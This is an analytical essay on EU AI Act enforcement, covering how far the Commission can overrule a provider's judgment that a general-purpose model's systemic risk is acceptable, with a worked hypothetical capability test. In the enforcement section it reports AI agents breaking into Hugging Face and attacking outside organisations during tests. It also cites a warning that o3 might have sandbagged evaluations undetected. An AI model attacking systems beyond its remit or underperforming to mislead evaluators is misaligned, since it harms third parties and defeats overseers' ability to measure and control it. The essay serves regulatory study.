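# How far the EU can overrule an AI provider's finding that systemic risk is acceptable

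## Who decides whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable

The Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, puts extra duties on providers, the companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build products on them. Providers must assess and reduce their models' systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the chain of businesses that use the model. "High-impact" capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

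In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gave examples of the harms in question: a model might help somebody cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster or carry out cyberattacks, escape human control, manipulate people in harmful ways, or endanger their fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for providers of such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement was published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit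 concerned with AI risk.

The Act does not forbid providers from selling models with systemic risk. Some risk remains after all the tests and safeguards, so someone has to judge whether it is acceptable.

### Three decision-makers, two reviews

The provider is the first to judge whether its model's systemic risk is acceptable. It tests the model, estimates the risks and records its finding, known as the acceptance determination. Unlike a new medicine, a general-purpose AI model does not need official authorisation before it can be sold in the EU. The public authority gets involved, if at all, only after the provider has made its determination and released the model.

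The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews a provider's finding on systemic risk through the AI Office, one of its departments. The office's staff read the documents and test the models, but the Commission makes the formal decisions. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on evaluation methods. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as its strongest measure, order a provider to take the model off the EU market.

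A provider can challenge such an order in the EU's General Court, which can annul the Commission's decision. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The Commission reviews the provider's determination, and the court then examines the Commission's reasons and evidence to rule on whether its decision is lawful. The AI Act mostly determines how strictly the Commission may check the provider, while the EU treaties and judgments from other fields mostly determine how strictly the court will check the Commission. The two reviews can therefore differ in strictness. Even if the Commission owes the provider's opinion no deference, the court might defer heavily to the Commission or require it to defend every step of its reasoning.

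There are at least three possible positions, and no article of the AI Act explicitly settles which is right. The first is that the Commission must accept a provider's finding that the risk is acceptable unless that finding is unreasonable. The second is that the Commission judges the risk for itself and the courts correct only clear errors. The third is that the Commission may disagree with the provider but must prove its case to a court that examines the evidence.

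### Review and proof

Three legal concepts run through the whole dispute, and people often mix them up.

The standard of review is how closely one decision-maker checks another's judgment. For example, when a student disputes an exam mark, one university might have a second examiner mark the script afresh, while another might let the second examiner change the mark only if no sensible examiner could have given it. If the second examiner thinks a 58 should have been a 62, the mark rises at the first university but stays the same at the other. EU courts have traditionally been close to the second approach on technical questions. They overturn a technical judgment for a "manifest error of assessment", an error serious enough to make the judgment implausible.

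The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as established. A restaurant manager will send a cook home for the day on a mere suspicion of flu, but she will want much stronger evidence before dismissing the same cook for stealing from the till.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a landlord finds a scratch on the floor after a tenant moves out, and nobody photographed the floor at the start. The tenant gets the deposit back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the scratch, but loses it if the tenant has to prove that the scratch was already there.

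Standards of review apply to judgments, and standards of proof apply to facts. The share of hacking tasks a model can solve is a fact, or close to one, but deciding whether that share makes the model too dangerous to sell is a judgment. Testing makes the distinction less clear, because the result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities, which is itself a choice. Tests can therefore easily produce conflicting evidence, in which case the burden of proof decides the outcome.

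### What Article 55(1) requires and what it leaves open

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the development, the placing on the market or the use of the model.
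- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- They must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55(1) requires a provider to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how far. It sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, no ceiling on expected damage and no score that a model must stay under, and it does not use the word "acceptable". The obligation is closer to a duty to drive with care than to a speed limit, so a provider accused of breaching it has more room to dispute the accusation than it would under a numerical limit.

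The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 fills part of the gap. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to show compliance until formal European standards exist, and a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its opening objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider could follow every measure in the Code and still, in principle, breach Article 55. The Code's caveat does not specify how much weight adherence carries as evidence, and much of the first review depends on that.

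### How a provider reaches its finding under the Code

Commitment 4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter introduces the idea of acceptable risk. A signatory first sets its criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, which is its general policy for managing risk. For each systemic risk it has identified, it defines tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

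The provider chooses what to measure and where each tier lies. It must then justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is somewhat circular, because a risk is acceptable if it passes the criteria, and the criteria are good if they ensure that the risk is acceptable. Commitment 4 contains no outside figure against which to check the criteria. Samwald and colleagues instead offer general principles, which can conflict. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before science has fully established a risk, has an "important role" where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

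The provider then applies its criteria to the model with a safety margin. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limits, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model's capabilities may improve after the test. The assessment may also be wrong, and the Code mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and "under-elicitation", a tester's failure to draw out everything the model can do. The safeguards may fail because somebody gets round them or switches them off.

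The Code sets no formula or minimum for the margin, so the margin is in effect the provider's own estimate of how wrong it may be. A reviewer who shows that the provider's measurement was a few points off has not shown that the finding was wrong, because the margin is meant to absorb such errors. An error larger than the margin casts doubt on both the finding and the margin.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and determination. The Commission can order much the same steps, so a signatory that accepts the AI Office's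 view of the facts has already committed to most of what the Commission could require.

Before placing a model on the market, the provider draws up a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the provider decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. Other parts of the report contain the evidence, including all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

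The provider need not send the AI Office this report until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send without delay an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, such as a serious incident or a better method of testing. For its most capable models, it must in any case send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

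A provider that has followed Measure 7.2 has recorded what it measured, where it drew the line on acceptable risk, and what conditions would prove its finding wrong. The Commission can use that record to argue that the provider broke its own rules, which is much easier than arguing that the rules were too lax. But a provider that knows this has a reason to write its conditions vaguely.

Several people inside a provider share responsibility for systemic risk. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*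 (2026) includes a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. A finding that has survived an independent challenge inside the company may deserve more weight from an outside reviewer, though no rule requires this.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

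### Enforcement so far

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the AI Office held technical dialogues with providers about their risk assessments. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems through a reform package called the Digital Omnibus, but that delay never directly affected the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the package was still being negotiated. On 10 August 2026, a regulation entered into force that governs how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces its text.

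The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55.

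The formal requests in August followed a series of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. During tests over the summer, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. At that point it had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

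By October both companies had received them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Uuk recounts that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The question about risk assessment is the closest the Commission has publicly come to second-guessing a provider's finding that systemic risk is acceptable.

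Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a 6 December article that relies on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

If the investigations do open, the first dispute may be over whether the Act covers the two incidents rather than over risk. Lawyers have questioned whether it does, since both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research activities. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That view has some support, because Article 55(1) covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code have agreed not to proceed even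 with development unless the risks are acceptable. But the research exemption could still apply, and no court has ruled on how it fits with these provisions.

No court has ruled on how far the Commission can overrule a provider's finding that systemic risk is acceptable. The Commission has announced no decision rejecting such a finding, so the EU courts have had none to review. The wording of the Act and the Code is settled, but how judges would treat a contested capability test can only be inferred from other fields.

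### An invented dispute

Suppose a provider called Halden has signed the Code and is worried about cyber offence. It has a large pool of hard hacking tasks, and under its Framework it will not release a model that solves 50% of them. It keeps a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so its working ceiling is 40%. Halden tests its new model on 40 tasks from the pool, and the model solves 15 of them, or 37.5%. Halden finds the risk acceptable, says so in its Model Report and releases the model.

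The AI Office then runs its own test on 40 new tasks from the same pool, and puts more effort into drawing out the model's abilities. The model solves 22 of the tasks, or 55%.

| | Tasks solved out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's tier for refusing release | 20 | 50% |
| Halden's ceiling, after the safety margin | 16 | 40% |
| Halden's own test | 15 | 37.5% |
| The AI Office's test | 22 | 55% |

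On Halden's figures the model passes with one task to spare. On the AI Office's figures it fails even without the margin.

Halden can reply that the two tests used different tasks, and that with only 40 in each, luck accounts for some of the gap. It can also argue that the AI Office may have put more effort into eliciting the model's capabilities than any real attacker would. And Halden chose the 50% limit itself, perhaps cautiously, so a model somewhat above it may still be safe enough to sell. The AI Office can answer that the Code names under-elicitation as something the margin must cover, and that the 10-point margin did not cover the 17.5-point gap.

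These disagreements differ in kind. The share of the pool the model can solve is a question of fact, on which someone bears the burden of proof. How much effort a fair test should include is a technical judgment. Whether the 10-point margin and the 50% tier were appropriate is closer to a decision about how much danger the public should accept. A reviewer could reasonably be strict about the share and lenient about the tier, or the reverse.

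Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its assessment was materially inaccurate, and the regulator's score of 55% looks like such a ground. But Halden carries out the update itself. If it repeats its analysis, attributes the gap to the AI Office's method and again finds the risk acceptable, the Commission has to decide whether it can order anything, and what it would have to show first.

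## What the Commission can demand and order, and what it must show at each step

Before Halden received any order, it would probably hear from the AI Office informally. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office needs no particular evidence to start a dialogue, but the provider must be willing to take part. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

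The formal powers are in Articles 90 to 94. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended much of the Act but not these articles. Their current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission therefore cannot yet fully use these powers against those models.

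The table sets out the threshold for each power. The Board is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit.

| Power | Who acts | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific Panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | For anything beyond the documents the provider must keep anyway, that the information is "necessary" to assess compliance |
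| Evaluation to check compliance (Article 92(1)(a)) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient" |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk (Article 92(1)(b)) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | No stated threshold |
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93(1)(a)) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Measures to mitigate risk (Article 93(1)(b)) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate", plus "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation |
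| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |

None of these thresholds mentions the provider's determination that the risk is acceptable. The Commission must show something about the risk or about compliance, but Articles 90 to 94 do not require it to refute the provider's finding or defer to it.

### From a suspicion to a test

The Scientific Panel can raise an alert on fairly limited evidence, as long as it gives the relevant facts and its reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use its other powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. The Commission can also act without an alert. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a dedicated channel, and a provider's own staff can use a whistleblower tool. The Commission announced both in August.

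The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the documentation that every provider of a systemic-risk model must draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It could demand from Halden the logs of the 40 hacking tasks, the number of attempts the model had at each, and the reasoning behind the 50% tier. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request, but it must substantiate its case and show that access is necessary and proportionate to its own tasks.

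Evaluating the model is a bigger step, and what the AI Office must show depends on its ground for doing so. To check whether Halden has complied with the Act, it must first find that the information from Halden is insufficient, but it needs no such finding to investigate systemic risk. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission by a trade association of technology companies, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. That is close to the wording of the compliance ground but goes beyond the wording of the systemic-risk ground. Article 78(2), which limits the AI Office to requesting data that is strictly necessary, gives CCIA Europe a stronger argument. In a dispute over an acceptance determination, the AI Office would presumably rely on the systemic-risk ground and would then have to justify how much access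 it wanted.

The AI Office must consult the Board before any evaluation but does not need the Board's consent. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards before the Commission requests access. The Commission must give its reasons in the request.

### How far into the model the testers can go

Article 92 allows access through an API (the interface through which outside software uses a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lists possible means, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the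 provider's own employees have. It must specify the technical means and the time limit in a decision, and the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

CCIA Europe called the draft's version of this list "unlimited" and disproportionate. The objection that Article 92 doesn't cover weights and infrastructure looks weak, because the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is so open-ended. The objection to asking for everything in every case is stronger, and a provider could cite the requirement that access suit the objectives.

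Deep access matters because a model can underperform in a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by the testing organisation METR. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model might have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Uuk also asked the Commission to state that it may test versions of a model without their safety mitigations, to find out what the model can do without them. The final list does not mention such versions, but the provider must give access to all elements "necessary to achieve the objectives" of the evaluation, which probably covers them.

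The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replies that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 itself requires. If the dispute reached a court, Halden could not check how the AI Office got the model to solve 22 tasks without its own logs, and would depend on the Commission's records to contest the result.

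The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Two complaints about the March draft seem to have had some effect. Experts must now declare their interests, which Uuk had pressed for, and providers may submit observations on the experts appointed, which CCIA Europe had wanted. But under the implementing regulation, a provider's observations must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to.

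Article 92(2) allows the Commission to appoint experts "from the scientific panel" to carry out evaluations, so CCIA Europe's further objection, that the Act does not give the panel this task, fails. The concern about impartiality is harder to dismiss, because an expert who supported an alert against a model could then run the evaluation used to justify an order against it. A provider would raise this in court.

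### What the Commission needs for an order

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, under the Act's penalty clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The Commission can order a provider to mitigate risk only if the evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". No court has interpreted this phrase. The Commission can publish its own view of the Act, but its *General FAQ* accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On an ordinary reading, "substantiated" means that the Commission needs evidence, and "serious" means that a slight worry is not enough. A concern still requires less than proof. The AI Office's score for Halden, 22 tasks out of 40, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 69%.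 The score therefore does not prove that the model can solve more than half of the whole pool, which is Halden's limit for release, but it may well be enough for a serious concern that the model can.

The concern must also arise from an Article 92 evaluation. A panel alert, a newspaper report of an incident or a provider's evasive answers are not enough on their own. For the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, this means the Commission cannot yet order mitigation measures under this provision unless it has evaluated the models as well as requested information.

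The wording requires concern about "a systemic risk" but doesn't require that the risk be unacceptable. Taken literally, this excludes few cases, since the Act singles out these models because they may pose systemic risks. The distinction between tolerable and intolerable risk therefore has to come from the word "serious" or from the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Halden would argue that its own safeguards make further mitigation unnecessary. The AI Office would point out that Halden itself chose 50% as the point at which it would refuse release.

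Article 93(1)(a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the ordinary duties of model providers, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy, publishing a summary of the training data and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative. Article 93(1)(a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This omission is still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and providers can use it to argue for deference.

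The Commission's most drastic powers are in Article 93(1)(c), which lets it restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The only stated condition is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", and the clause does not require an evaluation or a serious concern. Read literally, it would let the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to order an extra safeguard.

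The evaluation requirement is in point (b), not in the opening words that govern all three points. This counts against a provider who would argue that the legislator must have meant a recall to require at least as much as a mitigation measure. The difference also makes sense, because the Commission might need to restrict a model already being used in a large cyberattack before anyone had time to run 40 test tasks. In practice the difference may be smaller than the text suggests. The Commission would struggle to explain why a recall was "necessary" without solid evidence of the danger, though that evidence could come from an incident instead of a test.

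Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open another structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, in which companies can offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding of infringement.

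Both sides have reasons to settle through commitments. Halden might offer to limit its model's hacking abilities to vetted customers while maintaining that the original risk was acceptable. The Commission would get a binding safeguard without having to show serious and substantiated concern, since the provision on commitments does not require an evaluation. Nobody would rule on whether Halden had been right to find the risk acceptable. If many disputes ended in commitments, the courts would have few chances to decide how far the Commission can overrule a provider.

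### Time to reply and access to the file

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, that article safeguards model providers by applying Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (the policing of products on sale) to them, with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, headed *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company its remedies and the deadlines for using them. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

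The duty to state exact grounds may be the most useful of these to a provider. An order against Halden would have to identify the evidence and explain why it justified the particular measure, not just refer to "concerns about cyber capabilities". A court could later hold the Commission to that explanation.

Fines follow a separate procedure. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. Under the implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to send written observations of no more than 50 pages. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission can extend the deadline on a reasoned request, but it may ignore anything that arrives late.

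PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that the draft allowed only 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, or two months in complex cases, and for the option to waive the page limit. In a dispute about capability tests, the page limit is probably a smaller problem than the deadline, because task logs and statistical analyses can go into the annexes. Three weeks is short if the provider wants to repeat the Commission's tests.

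These rules on written observations apply to proceedings that may end in a fine, but not to requests for measures under Article 93. For those requests, the provider has only the 10 working days set by the market surveillance regulation. A company could therefore have about two weeks to argue against the withdrawal of its model but three weeks to argue against a fine, even if the withdrawal would cost it far more.

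The same gap exists for access to the Commission's file. The implementing regulation grants access only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings in a fine case. A provider facing a withdrawal order but no fine has no such right under that regulation and would have to rely on the stated grounds and on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality.

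In a fine case, the provider receives all documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider may see the whole file unredacted, on terms the Commission sets, but they may not pass on what they read. So Halden's engineers, who know the model best, could not examine the unredacted evidence, and Halden would have to find outsiders able to check a state-of-the-art cyber evaluation.

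Even those outsiders have no right to the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. Whether the logs of an AI Office test count as internal documents is unclear. If they do, the provider might see the score and the description of the method but not the transcripts that show how the testers reached that score. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and a provider would argue that it cannot properly exercise its right to be heard without the transcripts.

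Closing a fine case does not mean the Commission approves the provider's finding. The Commission can reopen the case if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the decision rested on misleading information, or the systemic risks change significantly. The draft allowed reopening "at any time". The final text drops that phrase, but its list of reasons is still not exhaustive.

### Orders on a first-sight finding

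Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a power that Articles 90 to 94 do not mention. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including stopping it from making a model available on the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the AI Act. The matter must also be urgent, because of a risk of serious damage to health or safety or on other public-interest grounds that the Act covers.

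Here, unlike for mitigation measures, the Commission does not have to evaluate the model first, but it must point to an apparent infringement. Halden's high score on the AI Office's test is not itself an infringement, because Article 55 sets no maximum score. The Commission would need to argue that Halden had broken a duty, for instance by using testing methods that fell short of the state of the art and so missed much of what the model could do.

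CCIA Europe argued in April that the AI Act did not allow the Commission to give itself this power, and that the Commission should delete the provision. The principle behind the objection is sound, because an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers that the law does not contain. The Commission cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis. Article 92(6) concerns the arrangements for evaluations, and an interim order does not depend on an evaluation. Of the two, only Article 101(6) could therefore support the power. It requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

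An order to take a model off the market does not fit that description well. It is not a safeguard for the provider, and it is hard to call it an arrangement for deciding on a fine. The timing fits badly too, since the Commission can use the interim power only before the proceedings begin. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, do not mention interim measures, only that the Commission may "request measures" before opening proceedings, which is the language of Article 93.

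The Digital Omnibus strengthens the objection. In the same month that the Commission adopted the implementing regulation, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They wrote these powers, with limits and safeguards, into the Act itself, in a new Article 75a. They gave the AI Office no such powers over the models themselves.

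The Commission's best answer is that it already had the power. Article 93(1)(c) lets it restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate, and Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation lets it act without a prior hearing in urgent cases. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes an urgent use of an existing power and adds conditions to it. Article 93(1)(c) also shows that CCIA Europe went too far in suggesting that the Act provides for such intervention only against AI systems. The Commission could also cite Camera Care, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice held that it could take interim measures although the legislation did not mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise be ineffective.

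Uuk supports the interim power by citing the precautionary principle and arguing that harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to the products built on it. Those are good reasons to have such a power, but they do not show that the legislator granted it.

Article 101(6) probably does not support the interim power by itself. The Commission could defend an order under Article 5(3) only by showing that Article 93 would have allowed the same order. Camera Care helps the Commission only on that basis, because the power in that case came from the main legislation. No court has ruled on the point. An urgent decision under Article 93(1)(c) would be safer and easier to enforce. The Act expressly provides for fines on providers that ignore a measure requested under Article 93, but it has no matching provision for interim orders.

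Uuk also criticised the draft for allowing interim measures only before proceedings open, which he called arbitrary because investigations of complex models may take a long time. The Commission kept the restriction. If it opens formal proceedings over the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents, it can no longer use Article 5(3), as worded, in those cases, and any urgent order will have to come under Article 93 or from a court.

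## The view that the provider's judgment stands unless it is unreasonable

Articles 90 to 94 do not require the Commission to either respect or ignore a provider's finding. A provider can argue that, because the Act makes it the first judge of its model's risk, the AI Office should ask only whether the provider reached its finding properly and whether a competent provider could have reached it on the same evidence. On this view, a finding that passes both tests stands, even if the AI Office would have been more cautious.

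Under this view, the AI Office could still reject a finding that rests on outdated tests, ignores an inconvenient result or departs from the provider's own Framework. It could also reject a tier so high that no competent developer would choose it. But if it accepted the provider's measurements and reasoning, it could not overturn the finding just because it preferred a lower level of risk.

Support for this view comes in pieces, and some of the people who supply them would reject the whole.

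### Effort and result

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Lawyers in many European countries distinguish a duty of effort from a duty of result. A doctor with a duty of effort must treat a patient with proper care but does not promise a cure. A courier with a duty of result breaks a promise to deliver a parcel if it never arrives, however hard the courier tried.

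Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, which means making it smaller, but doesn't specify how small. This sounds like a doctor's duty to take care without guaranteeing a cure. The duty to test with state-of-the-art methods also concerns how the provider works. On this reading, a provider breaches Article 55 by being careless, and a finding that later proves wrong is not in itself a breach. A reviewer should therefore look at how much care the provider took.

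The reading of "mitigate" is probably right, but it does not follow that the AI Office must defer, because somebody still has to decide whether the effort was good enough. The Court of Justice faced a similar question in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a data protection case from December 2023. Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems, and the data of more than six million people ended up online. EU law requires organisations to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk. The Court held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, which fits a duty of effort. It also accepted that organisations have some discretion in choosing their measures, but it told national courts to examine the substance of those measures against the actual risks, not just how the organisation had meant to comply.

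That case concerned a different law, and national courts did the checking, but it shows that EU law can combine a duty of effort with close review of substance.

Signatories of the Code have a further problem because they have promised something closer to a result. Under Commitment 1, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a provider's Framework is meant to set out the measures that "ensure" its systemic risks are acceptable. A voluntary code cannot change what Article 55 means, but the Commission would cite that word against a signatory.

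### Two meanings of "reasonable"

The fullest scholarly defence of reasonableness in judging AI risk is Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023). It addresses the draft of Article 9, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or policing, not general-purpose models. The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino called unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

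The evidence came from medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. After the Commission insisted that cost should play no part, the industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's proposed wording, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They took four factors from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how burdensome precautions are, and how much those precautions reduce the activity's usefulness. To give risk more weight than burden, they suggested the test of "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate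 to the risk. Some regulators require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. Such a test could be very demanding for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies the same idea to the final text. It says regulators and courts will probably ask whether a competent actor in the field would have considered the provider's measures suitable and sufficient.

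A provider could quote both works, but neither fully supports its case. In negligence law, the defendant's conduct must be reasonable, and the court decides for itself whether it was. The defendant does not win merely by showing that its opinion fell within a sensible range. The deferential view instead uses reasonableness to limit how closely the reviewer may look. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue for reasonableness as a standard of conduct and show no sympathy for using it to limit review. They want regulators to make or at least guide judgments of acceptable risk, partly because commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in the way that lowers their costs.

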